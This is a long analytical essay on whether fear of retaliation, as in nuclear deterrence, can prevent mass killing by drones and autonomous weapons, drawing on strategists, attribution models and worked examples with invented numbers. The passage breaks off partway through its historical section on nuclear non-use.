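# Can nuclear-era deterrence prevent mass killing by drones and autonomous weapons?

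## The argument and the terms it uses

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that it is not worth making. Since the late 1940s, strategists have used the word mainly about nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each built enough of them to destroy the other, and the two never went to total war. Small armed drones, which are far cheaper, have spread in recent years through the wars in Ukraine, the Caucasus and the Middle East, and software is taking over part of the pilot's work. Some people fear that such weapons will let a government, a militia or even a few individuals kill on a scale that once required an army. Others answer that people have had the means of mass killing for generations, that fear of the consequences has held them back, and that drones will be no different.

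Set out in full, that answer has four steps:

1. Cheap means of killing large numbers of people have existed for a long time.
2. Those who held such means have mostly not used them, because they feared retaliation.
3. Armed drones, including autonomous ones that pick their own targets, add another means of mass killing but give nobody a new motive for it.
4. So the same fear will restrain those who hold drones.

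Step 2 claims that the holders mostly refrained, which is a matter of record, and that fear was the reason, which is only one possible explanation. Lack of skill, lack of any wish to kill at random, moral revulsion and the unreliability of some weapons would all leave much the same record. Step 3 also has a gap. Attacks become more likely when somebody acquires a new motive, but also when attacking becomes easier, cheaper or less risky for someone who already has one. The conclusion follows only if drones leave the overall difficulty, expense and risk of attacking roughly unchanged.

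### Five terms from the study of deterrence

Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening to make the attacker suffer for it afterwards, as when a shop puts up a sign promising to prosecute thieves. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it likely to fail or not worth carrying out, as when the shop locks its expensive goods in a glass cabinet. Nuclear deterrence works almost entirely by punishment. A country doesn't need to be able to stop an attacker's missiles so long as the attacker expects missiles in return. Zachary Kallenborn's 2020 study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, gives the standard example of Washington using open and implied threats of nuclear retaliation to discourage a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

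Such threats work only if the attacker believes them, and credibility is the extent of that belief. A parent who threatens to cancel the family holiday unless a child finishes his vegetables has a credibility problem, because the child knows that the parent has paid for the flights and wants to go. Nuclear threats have the same problem whenever carrying them out would hurt the threatener more than the offence did. For example, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were not high enough to risk a Russian strike in return.

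Attribution means establishing who made an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that aggressors hold back only if they think they might get caught, and that a nuclear attacker has to consider satellites that detect launches and forensic work on the bomb. The untraceable weapons it warns about are cyberattacks and slow-acting biological agents.

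Writers disagree about how easily drone attacks could be traced to their source. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against weapons that select and kill people on their own, published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* in 2020. In the discussion below it, the institute's side expected such weapons to be harder to trace. But Kallenborn expects that whoever sent a massive swarm would lose any plausible deniability, especially if the victim brought down some of the drones.

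The last term is the retaliation threshold, the level of harm below which a victim will not carry out its main threat. The shop with the sign will call the police over a stolen television but not over a grape eaten in the fruit aisle. Regular customers know this, so some eat the grapes. *Drone swarms herald an age of excitement and angst*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a military equivalent, in which drone attacks stay below the level at which NATO's members would want to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause on collective defence.

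### Who makes the argument

The shortest statement of the argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines a state that uses AI-run weapons for conquest. He writes that some people might "put their faith in the nuclear deterrent", since anyone facing such weapons can threaten a nuclear response, but he is not sure that the deterrent would survive very capable AI. This version is much narrower than the four-step argument. It covers a nuclear-armed country, or presumably one with a nuclear-armed protector, that faces conquest by another state, but not a crowd facing massacre by a militia.

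Goldstein and Salib develop the same argument more carefully. They suppose that only one country has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That country could field millions of combat drones, each flown by an AI as skilled as a fighter ace, and could expect to win any conventional war. Its rivals could still destroy it if they kept the ability to strike back after a first strike, which strategists call assured retaliation or second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib conclude that, in that case, a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

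Their conclusion depends on two conditions. AGI must not find a way to disable the nuclear arsenals, a possibility they leave open, and the stakes must be high enough to make the nuclear threat credible. When nuclear powers fight through clients and allies, neither side normally uses or threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the side with the better conventional forces can expect to win. A country with AGI might therefore pick such fights "with impunity". So the most careful defence of nuclear deterrence against drones also implies that drones could bring more war in places where no nuclear power's own survival is at stake.

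The broader claim, that the whole record of past weapons should reassure people about drones, appears mostly in discussion threads. In July 2026 Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, published an essay arguing that attackers who do not care whom they kill could soon use small autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction (Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*). One reader replied that weapons of mass destruction have mainly served defence, and that after the two atomic bombs of 1945 the two most powerful militaries in history tried hard to avoid anything that might escalate. The reader argued that drones would suit the same role, because even a weak state could use them to threaten unacceptable retaliation without the wider destruction of a nuclear strike. The reader also thought that building a fleet on that scale would take a visible industrial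 effort, beyond the reach of an insurgent group or a lone attacker.

In the exchange under *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, another reader argued that conventional weapons could already kill the populations of whole countries if used completely indiscriminately. Laws and norms forbid this, and would presumably cover drones too. A third reader was somewhat reassured that trucks and rifles have been available for decades, so we know roughly how often terrorists use them and with what effect.

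In reply, Choussat disputed this explanation. He attributes past restraint to the limitations of chemical and biological weapons, and to the luck that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and heavy industry. If many more people had access to nuclear weapons, he doubts that all of them would hold back forever. On his account, fear may have restrained the few governments that had nuclear weapons, but scarcity kept their number small, and cheap drones remove that scarcity. He agrees with his critic that drones would make usable deterrents, since their owner could threaten a city without the unpredictability of gas or germs. But he disputes that this makes the world safer. If minor powers all assemble fleets of drones, a small regional war could become extremely lethal.

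A further rival to the fear explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill at random and the few who do are bad at it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this "People Don't Do Things" (Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). He was writing about biological weapons, but a sceptic in the discussion of the Future of Life Institute's post had reasoned the same way about drones, arguing that comparably cheap and deadly attacks had long been possible and nobody had carried one out. This may well be the best part of the case for calm, but it is not deterrence, because people who have no wish to attack don't need to be deterred. It also gives little protection against the rare person who is both willing and competent. Mowshowitz replies that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, in which a few events cause most of the harm, so the first competent attempt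 could be a catastrophe.

One can accept the claim that drones bring no new motive and still reject the conclusion. In a post, the Future of Life Institute argues that technical difficulty, fear of capture, physical risk and moral aversion normally stop one person from killing another, and that a programmable weapon lowers or removes every one of them. Of these, deterrence by punishment depends on fear of capture. The sceptic asked in return whether anyone had yet made an unclaimed drone attack, and how the same weapons could make escalation more likely while seeming risk-free to their users. Both dangers can be real, but in different cases, because escalation follows when the victim names an attacker, rightly or wrongly, while the attacker goes unpunished when the victim cannot name one.

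### Reassurances of another kind

Some well-known arguments for calm do not rest on retaliation. In November 2017 campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists commit massacres with tiny self-guiding drones. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he says the film assumes that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre wrote that these assumptions range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

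Scharre relies on denial and on governments' control of their own arsenals. Evidence that drones get through defences, or that militants obtain them from armies, would weaken his case but not the argument from retaliation. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the film, and others disputed his assessment. In a 2018 reply for CNAS, Scharre attributed the disagreement as much to politics and institutions as to engineering.

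Robert J. Marks, whose book *The Case for Killer Robots* opposes a ban, argues that autonomous weapons are themselves a deterrent. In remarks carried by Mind Matters (2020), he says that a country that owns them makes its adversaries hesitate, because nobody wants a fight they know they will lose. The four-step argument instead treats autonomous weapons as the threat, which nuclear weapons or some other form of retaliation must deter.

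### The case that small attacks will slip through

Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, made the opposing claim in *The future of war is bizarre and terrifying* (2021). He thought that most new military technologies lend themselves less to a great war than to constant sniping and harassment, and that assassination drones, cyberattacks, information operations and biological weapons could bring endless minor attacks "below the threshold of massive retaliation". His fullest example was hacking. He thought that threatening war over a hack would be a very bad idea, and that it was unclear whether hacking back would deter a state like Russia or China. If the attacks did only economic damage and did not kill anyone directly, he thought they might simply become part of daily life. He was more tentative about drones, whose short range then limited their use for assassination, but he expected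 that the killers who used them would not keep to battlefields or to wartime. He called for more deterrence, of new kinds, and feared that without it everyone would be "always on the offense".

Smith only partly contradicts the people who trust nuclear weapons, because fear of all-out war could prevent the largest attacks without preventing smaller ones. It could even encourage smaller attacks, since an attacker who expects both sides to avoid all-out war has less to fear from starting a small war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. How much it weakens the four-step argument depends on what counts as mass killing. A hundred attacks that each kill ten people take as many lives as one massacre of a thousand, but no single attack in the series would justify the victim carrying out its gravest threat.

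### Drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose human operator chooses the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on who or what picks the target, regardless of how the aircraft is flown, so most of the small drones that do the killing in Ukraine are remotely piloted, even though software may take over the last stretch of the flight, as Choussat describes. Amodei likewise wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare there was not yet fully autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are neither new nor controversial, such as the automated systems that have guarded ships for years by shooting down incoming missiles. Diplomats and scholars still disagree about the exact wording of the definitions, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposed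 a framework for them as recently as November.

Autonomy matters to deterrence because it reduces the number of people an attack needs. With guns, tanks and ordinary aircraft, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people who take part in the killing, according to the Future of Life Institute's post. If weapons find their own targets, one person's decision can kill many with very little support. A government that plans a massacre with soldiers needs thousands of them to obey, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan.

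A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. The Cipher Brief gives the example of a dozen armed drones that exchange enemy positions and strike results and adjust their next moves, and it cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun to use such swarms. Kallenborn uses the term "drones en masse" for many drones flying at once that are coordinated entirely by human operators or advance programming. Press reports often call both swarms. The difference matters because Kallenborn thinks independent groups would find a true swarm particularly hard to develop.

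A swarm's owner can also choose its size, from a handful of drones that signals hostility to hundreds of thousands sent against a city, and Kallenborn notes that a state could use this to control how far a crisis escalates. Even the smallest nuclear weapon doesn't allow such gradual escalation, which is why drones suit Smith's prediction. Kallenborn is more doubtful about swarms as a means of retaliation, and disagrees with the reader who thought they would suit it. A strategic deterrent has to be reliable, and an enemy with many possible defences against drones may doubt that the threat would work.

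Weapon of mass destruction (WMD) usually means a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon, and people disagree about whether any drones qualify. Kallenborn cites the researcher Seth Carus, who counted 20 definitions in use within the US government alone, some based on the type of weapon and others on its effect. Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify because they can cause mass casualties and cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers. The label can change the retaliation threshold. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll he cites, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war, but 63 per cent favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. If the public came to see drone massacres as it sees chemical attacks, leaders might find it easier to punish them.

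### Four kinds of attacker

Retaliation requires a target, and the four kinds of attacker differ greatly in what they expose. Nuclear-armed states have cities, armies and governments in known places. They can also retaliate, so a nuclear threat against them is credible only when the stakes are highest. Goldstein and Salib think that the United States could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation over an invasion of its own territory, but probably not over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

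States without nuclear weapons should be the easiest to deter, because they have as much to lose as nuclear states and cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. But many of their likely victims have no nuclear weapons either, and no ally who would use them on their behalf. The nuclear precedent offers little to these victims, who must rely on whatever conventional punishment they can manage. Choussat expects advanced drones to matter more to rogue states than to superpowers, because rogue states would gain a way to threaten cities that they now lack, and could then answer threats with their own.

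When a group attacks on behalf of a state, the victim has to establish both who launched the attack and who was behind it. It must then choose between punishing the group, which may have little to lose, and punishing a sponsor that denies involvement. CEPA notes that Yemen's Houthi movement has carried out successful drone attacks on Saudi Arabia despite strong Saudi defences, and thinks it reasonable to expect that Iran's proxy groups will benefit from Iran's work on drone swarms. Some of these groups can still be deterred. One reader of Choussat's essay argued that those which hold territory, as Hamas and Hezbollah have done, are vulnerable to devastating retaliation and have to weigh the risk much as a state would.

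The argument fits independent groups and individuals worst. Some have wanted the destruction that retaliation would bring. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that Kallenborn cites, sought mass death in order to set off an apocalyptic civil war. Others have no territory to strike, and Choussat remarked in the discussion of his essay that a network of small mobile cells is well placed to absorb retaliation. The threat of retaliation can still restrain them indirectly. Another reader pointed out that a government that fears a reprisal from its neighbour has good reason to stop anyone from attacking that neighbour from its soil. This helps only where the government controls the territory. For a cell or a single person inside the victim's own country, the readers who were not alarmed relied on intelligence services, which have a good record of catching groups that need to coordinate, and on the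 difficulty of keeping a large project secret. If these safeguards deter attacks at all, they do so by denial.

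## Theory: the conditions under which deterrence works

Retaliation costs an attacker something only if it comes, and it comes only if the victim works out who attacked and then decides to hit back. Let a be the chance of correct attribution, r the chance that the victim retaliates against an attacker it has identified, and C the harm that this retaliation would do. The attacker should then expect to lose a × r × C. Against that it sets what the attack might bring: a gain G with some chance of success s, minus K, the cost of mounting the attack at all. K includes money and effort but also the danger to whoever carries the attack out. An attacker who cares only about consequences will hold back when

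a × r × C > s × G − K

Punishment affects the left side of this condition and denial affects the right, because a good defence makes success less likely (a lower s) or the attempt more expensive (a higher K). All six quantities are the attacker's estimates, including r, which represents credibility. A victim that is able to trace an attack and determined to retaliate therefore deters nobody if the attacker believes it is neither. Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the subject, wrote that deterrence means "not just estimating enemy intentions but influencing them".

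Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives an older, related condition by the political scientist Alexander George, in which a threat works if p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the chance of retaliation, C and R are the cost and damage that the aggressor expects to suffer, and B is the benefit. George counts the benefit only when no retaliation follows, as if retaliation also reversed the gain. That suits an invasion, which a counter-attack might reverse, better than a killing, because retaliation doesn't bring back the dead. The first condition above therefore counts the attacker's gain even if retaliation follows.

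### A nuclear strike and a drone killing

These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose a government considers a nuclear strike that would gain it 100 if nobody retaliated. It estimates a 95 per cent chance of being correctly identified as the attacker, a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, and damage of 1,000 from that retaliation. Another government considers using a drone to kill one official of a rival state, for a net gain of 5. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that the rival will trace the drone and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it will respond in any way that hurts, causing damage of 50.

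| Attack (invented numbers) | a | r | C | Expected punishment | Net gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 855 | 100 | Yes |
| Drone killing of one official | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 2.5 | 5 | No |
| Drone killing, better attribution | 0.95 | 0.1 | 50 | 4.75 | 5 | No |
| Drone killing, better attribution and firmer resolve | 0.95 | 0.2 | 50 | 9.5 | 5 | Yes |

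A nuclear threat can work despite serious doubts about whether anyone would carry it out, because the punishment is far larger than the gain. Even if the attacker thought the victim only 11 per cent likely to retaliate, the expected punishment would be 104.5, still more than the gain.

The drone killing has no such margin, and better attribution alone doesn't create one. Even if attribution were certain, the expected punishment would be only 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is no more than the gain. Doubling r while attribution stays at 50 per cent also gives 5. To deter the killing, the victim has to improve both or threaten a heavier punishment, which is less credible as a response to a single death.

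Better defence can also deter an attack. Suppose the net gain of 5 comes from a 60 per cent chance of winning 10, less a cost of 1. If better protection halves the chance of success, the net gain drops to 2. That is below the expected punishment of 2.5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though the threat has not changed.

The same calculation can also show deterrence failing, which weakens the argument for calm. Suppose that the attacker once had to send a gunman, whose probable capture raised the cost of the attack to 4. The net gain from the killing was then only 2, so an expected punishment of 2.5 was enough to prevent it. A drone lowers the cost to 1 and raises the net gain to 5, so the same threat no longer deters the attacker, who wants the official dead just as much as before.

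Multiplying chances by costs is a simplification, because it treats a 10 per cent risk of losing 50 as equal to a certain loss of 5, whereas a government may fear a small chance of annihilation far more than that. The quantity that is too low to deter differs among the four kinds of attacker. It is usually *r* for a nuclear-armed state and *a* for a government that works through a militia, so the condition is easiest to meet against a state that has no nuclear weapons and attacks openly. For a person who expects to die in the attack, or who hopes that retaliation will start a wider war, *C* is close to zero or even counts as a gain, so raising *a* and *r* has no effect and the victim can rely only on denial.

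### One massacre or a hundred small attacks

Suppose next that killing a thousand people at once would be worth 100 to an attacker and would bring the same response as the nuclear strike. The attacker expects to lose 855, so it holds back. Now suppose it kills them ten at a time, in a hundred attacks worth 1 each. The victim traces half of the attacks but retaliates for only one traced attack in fifty, since ten deaths seldom seem worth a war. The attacker loses 50 in each reprisal. The expected punishment per attack is 0.5 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.5, half of what the attack brings. Over the whole campaign, the attacker expects to gain 100 and lose 50. The chance of at least one reprisal is about 63 per cent, but the attacker can accept that as a routine loss. Even if the victim traced every attack, the attacker's expected loss would only equal its gain.

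These figures assume that the victim judges each attack separately. In practice r would probably rise as the deaths mounted, and a hundred attacks leave more evidence than one. The victim could also announce that it will retaliate for the attacks' combined toll. But this works only if the attacker believes it, and the attacker can test the threat with one more small attack, which by itself would not be worth a war.

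### From Brodie to the stability-instability paradox

Cold War strategists met the same difficulty on a larger scale after they came to rely on punishment. Within days of the news from Hiroshima, Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, turned from sea power to writing a book on atomic strategy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. He wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars, and must now be to avert them.

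Brodie (1946) began his reasoning with denial in *Implications for Military Policy*. He argued that before the atomic bomb, a country could hope that its air defences would keep pace with attackers, because fighters and anti-aircraft guns could do very well against bombers. Long-range rockets did get through, but they were expensive, inaccurate and could be used only once. Atomic weapons ended that hope, because a defence that shoots down nine bombers in ten works well against ordinary bombs but fails disastrously against atomic ones. That left the threat of retaliation. If a country could use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation in kind, that would "clearly encourage aggression", Brodie wrote in a passage reprinted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). He therefore thought that the first step for the United States was to guarantee that it could retaliate after being attacked,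 an idea that strategists later called assured retaliation.

Drones fall between the rockets and the atomic bombs that Brodie compared. They can be far cheaper and more accurate than the rockets, but each does much less damage than an atomic bomb. Stopping nine in ten drones would save most of the people at risk, so denial can work against drones in a way it never could against nuclear warheads.

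The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the clearest account of denial and punishment in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Strategists had tended to treat deterrence and defence as separate subjects, and Snyder wanted to join them in a single theory. For Snyder, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's ability to do harm. Yamashita contrasts the two kinds of deterrence in a table based on Snyder's work. Punishment threatens great damage, but the defender is less likely to inflict it, because the enemy may answer with equally terrible retaliation. An aggressor also finds it hard to estimate how bad the punishment would be. Denial threatens less damage, but the aggressor can estimate it quite well from published information about the defending forces. It is also much more likely to be carried out, because troops who come under attack normally shoot back.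 In the terms used here, punishment has a large C and a small r, and denial has a small C and a large r. Snyder admitted that the line between them is not absolutely sharp.

A small r causes little trouble when C is vast and the attack is big enough to provoke the response, but it becomes a problem with smaller attacks. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew on Snyder for the standard statement of the stability-instability paradox, in which a steady nuclear balance leaves both sides "relatively free to engage in provocations" on a smaller scale. He had in mind Western Europe, where NATO's ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet Union's. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Europeans had to ask whether Washington would risk those cities for theirs. Yamashita describes two resulting fears, that the Americans would stay out (abandonment) or that they would fight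 a nuclear war confined to Europe (entrapment). A small country that relies on a nuclear-armed protector against drone attacks has good reason to fear abandonment too.

One remedy was to station American soldiers where an invasion would have to kill them. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) cites Snyder's description of such troops as a "plate-glass window" that the aggressor must shatter, and gives the example of the army brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. These troops raise r, because a government that has lost its own soldiers finds it hard to do nothing. They are much less useful against a drone that flies past them to kill one person in the capital, because that attack kills none of the soldiers.

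### When the victim has several suspects

So far a has been a fixed number, as if it depended only on the victim's sensors and investigators. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) showed that it also depends on how everyone else behaves. The paper is about cyberattacks, whose source is harder to identify than a missile's. But it notes that the problem also arises in conventional war, and cites the soldiers without insignia who entered Ukraine in 2014 while Russia denied involvement.

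In this model, one defender faces several possible attackers, and chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees evidence that may be misleading, or no evidence at all, and decides whom to punish. It wants to punish the guilty party and avoid hitting an innocent one. If it gains 1 from any retaliation but loses 4 when the target is innocent, for example, it will retaliate only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Knowing this, each potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with how much the attack would raise its own risk of punishment. A country that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks has little to lose by attacking.

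In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then run a smaller risk and attack more often too, much as a child can take a biscuit fairly safely if his brother steals them every day. Baliga and colleagues prove that greater aggression by one attacker never makes any of the others more cautious. Attacks don't increase without limit, because an attacker is safer only if the defender suspects somebody else more, and that wouldn't change if every attacker doubled its attacks.

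So a can fall for one attacker even if the victim's investigators are as good as ever. A defender therefore can't deal with its enemies one at a time. Concentrating on the worst offenders tempts the others to attack, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky said in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* of an American policy that focused on China and Russia. If many states and militias come to own similar drones, each may be harder to identify as the attacker because any of the others could have been responsible.

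Better detection often helps deterrence, but in some cases in the model it makes matters worse. In the main case, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of all attacks. The Israeli attacks that it notices always look Israeli. Of all Saudi attacks, a third look Israeli and a third are unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran can be 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, so it retaliates.

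Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Evidence against Saudi Arabia, once conclusive, is now more likely to come from an Israeli attack than a Saudi one, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks whenever it can. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which weakens the evidence against Israel too, and Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible drops below 75 per cent. In the end both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates. A radar network that detected many more small drones without showing where they came from might do similar harm.

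Seeking certainty about who attacked can also weaken deterrence, even with a single suspect. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding it in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence now makes that guilt seem less likely, so the investigators hesitate in cases where they would once have acted. In the numerical version of this example, the attacker's use of its opportunities rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

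Improvements in detection always help the defender if they don't make it harder to tell who attacked. The defender gains from fewer false alarms. It also gains from detecting more attacks if it can identify the attacker in each new case, or if it detects more attacks by every potential attacker and identifies them as well as it did before. But it does better to miss an attack than to detect one and be unable to identify the attacker, because the unexplained incident casts doubt on the evidence against others.

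Committing in advance to a policy of retaliation also reduces attacks, though the defender does not retaliate more in every case. In one example, a single attacker strikes at every opportunity when the defender decides case by case, but at only a quarter of them when the defender has committed beforehand. The committed defender retaliates more often on strong evidence (75 per cent of the time instead of 50) and never on middling evidence, because most middling alarms are false once attacks are rare. Baliga and colleagues also find that a new, milder means of retaliation can weaken deterrence, since a defender who is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it in place of the harsher one. Cheap drones could have this effect because they would make reprisals easier to order and less damaging, raising r and lowering C.

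The model assumes that a defender who knows who attacked always wants to retaliate, so it leaves out the problem that troubled Snyder. The victim of a small drone attack by a nuclear power may know exactly who did it and still do nothing.

### When allies have to agree

If the victim belongs to an alliance, r also depends on how the allies decide. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance that owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to retaliate. No such alliance exists, and the American nuclear weapons in Europe remain under American control. In the model, the attacker gains B if nobody retaliates and loses C if the alliance does. If R is the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth (1 − R)B − RC on average, so the attacker goes ahead only if R is below B/(B + C). If B equals C, a 50 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to stop the attack.

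Each member forms its own view and votes for or against retaliation. Requiring more votes makes the alliance less likely to retaliate by mistake, but also less likely to respond to a real attack. Suppose an alliance has four members, each 85 per cent likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack and 5 per cent likely to do so when the adversary has done nothing. Aambø's formula gives a 99 per cent chance of retaliation after a real attack if two votes are enough, and 52 per cent if all four members must agree. The chance of retaliating by mistake is 1.4 per cent if two votes are enough and almost zero if all four must agree.

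A drone attack of doubtful origin is likely to leave the members less sure. If each votes for retaliation 60 per cent of the time after a real attack and 20 per cent of the time when there was none, a rule requiring two votes out of four still produces a response in 82 per cent of real cases. Unanimity produces one in only 13 per cent, and NATO decides by consensus. But the two-vote rule now also produces a mistaken reprisal in 18 per cent of cases where there was no attack.

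Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 such settings. Equal votes did best on average, and letting a single member decide did worst, because nobody then corrects that member's errors. When the four members had equal votes and two votes were enough to retaliate (Aambø calls this majority rule, although two of four is only half), the alliance retaliated after 92 per cent of real attacks and in 12 per cent of cases with no attack. These averages leave out one setting in which the members were hardly better than guessing. If the chance of retaliation is 92 per cent, attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker would gain more than about 11.5 times what it stands to lose.

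That makes collective deterrence look strong, but only against an adversary who weighs the gain from attacking against the whole risk of retaliation. By the reasoning of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker also considers the 12 per cent chance of suffering a reprisal when innocent, so attacking raises its risk by only 80 percentage points. Aambø also assumes that members judge independently and vote honestly. Real allies share intelligence, so they may all make the same mistake, and some would hesitate for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

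### Can drones themselves deter?

Some people who are not alarmed by drones expect them to serve as deterrents themselves. Kallenborn based his doubts about swarms in this role on four attributes: their capacity to inflict harm, the availability of defences against them, their stealth, and their persistence (how long they can keep posing a threat). He thought all four matter for a strategic deterrent, a weapon used mainly to discourage an enemy's gravest actions.

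Swarms rate highly for harm, since they act faster than a disease and depend less on the weather than gas does. Defences count against them, because people can jam a swarm, shoot at it, hack it or mislead its software, whereas they can do little against a nuclear explosion except shelter. By 2020 several hundred counter-drone systems were on the market. Stealth is a worse problem, because the numbers that make a swarm powerful also make it loud and conspicuous. An enemy that can find a force can destroy it first, and submarines protect a nuclear deterrent from this by hiding it in the ocean. Persistence varies, since small drones run on batteries and bad weather can ground them. Kallenborn therefore rated swarms highly as weapons of mass killing against unprotected people, but thought nuclear weapons the better deterrent.

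Kallenborn argues separately that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as WMD. He concedes that they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation, so his case rests on the scale of the harm and on their inability to spare civilians. The danger to civilians is greatest when a weapon both moves and chooses its own targets. His example is a gun turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which threatens almost nobody even if it picks its own targets, but could wander into a research station if it had wheels.

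Better software might enable autonomous weapons to tell soldiers from civilians. In 2020 Kallenborn did not expect this soon, although he noted that the roboticist Ronald Arkin thought such weapons might eventually do it better than people. The same ability would let a weapon seek out civilians, and Kallenborn warned that a genocidal government might want one that could. He proposed that the United States declare that armed, fully autonomous swarms fall under the treaties on WMD, and he thought the prospect of American intervention might discourage some governments from building them.

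The claim that drones suit weak states survives some of his objections, because he compares swarms with nuclear weapons, and a weak state may have no deterrent at all without drones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neighbour would gain 100 by invading, and that the weak state is 90 per cent likely to respond by sending its drones against the neighbour's cities, where they would do damage worth 500. The source of the attack would be obvious. If the neighbour expects its first strike and air defences to reduce the damage to 40 per cent of that, the expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.4 × 500 = 180, which is more than it would gain by invading. If it expects them to reduce the damage to 20 per cent, the expected punishment is only 90, which is less than the gain. A drone fleet can therefore deter while being much less reliable than a nuclear arsenal, but only while the neighbour believes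 that enough drones would survive and get through. When the neighbour starts to doubt this, it has a reason to strike the fleet early.

Sacks, writing about the United States and China, describes another way for autonomous weapons to deter. A country could, for example, blockade a stretch of sea with weapons programmed to attack any craft that crosses a set line. An approaching enemy cannot hope that a human commander will lose his nerve, so r is close to one. The blockade is most stable if the weapons behave predictably and the enemy knows it. If the enemy wrongly believes that they are predictable, the blockade deters only until somebody crosses the line, and if nobody knows how they will behave, both sides are gambling. Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons openly. A weak state would find this harder, since an open test shows a stronger neighbour what it must defend against.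 The blockade is also a form of denial, and would not help a state that plans to threaten distant cities.

Sacks also warns that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a fight, which lowers K in the condition above. A government whose drones deter invasion has less reason to avoid small attacks on its neighbours, and the same drones make those attacks easier to launch.

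## History: whether earlier means of mass killing were deterred

If fear of retaliation restrains people who hold the means of mass killing, they should mainly spare victims who can retaliate. If a moral ban restrains them, they should spare weak victims as well as strong ones. If the weapon is scarce or unreliable, they should rarely use it against anyone. The histories of nuclear weapons, poison gas and the bombing of cities are long enough to test these predictions.

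### Nuclear weapons

An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and had killed around 140,000 people by the end of that year, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026). A second bomb hit Nagasaki three days later. Together the bombs may have killed up to a quarter of a million people, according to *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview from IGCC, a University of California institute. Japan had no atomic bomb and no serious means of attacking American cities, so the only nuclear attacks in history were on a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

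Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which has surprised many people. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons by the 1980s.

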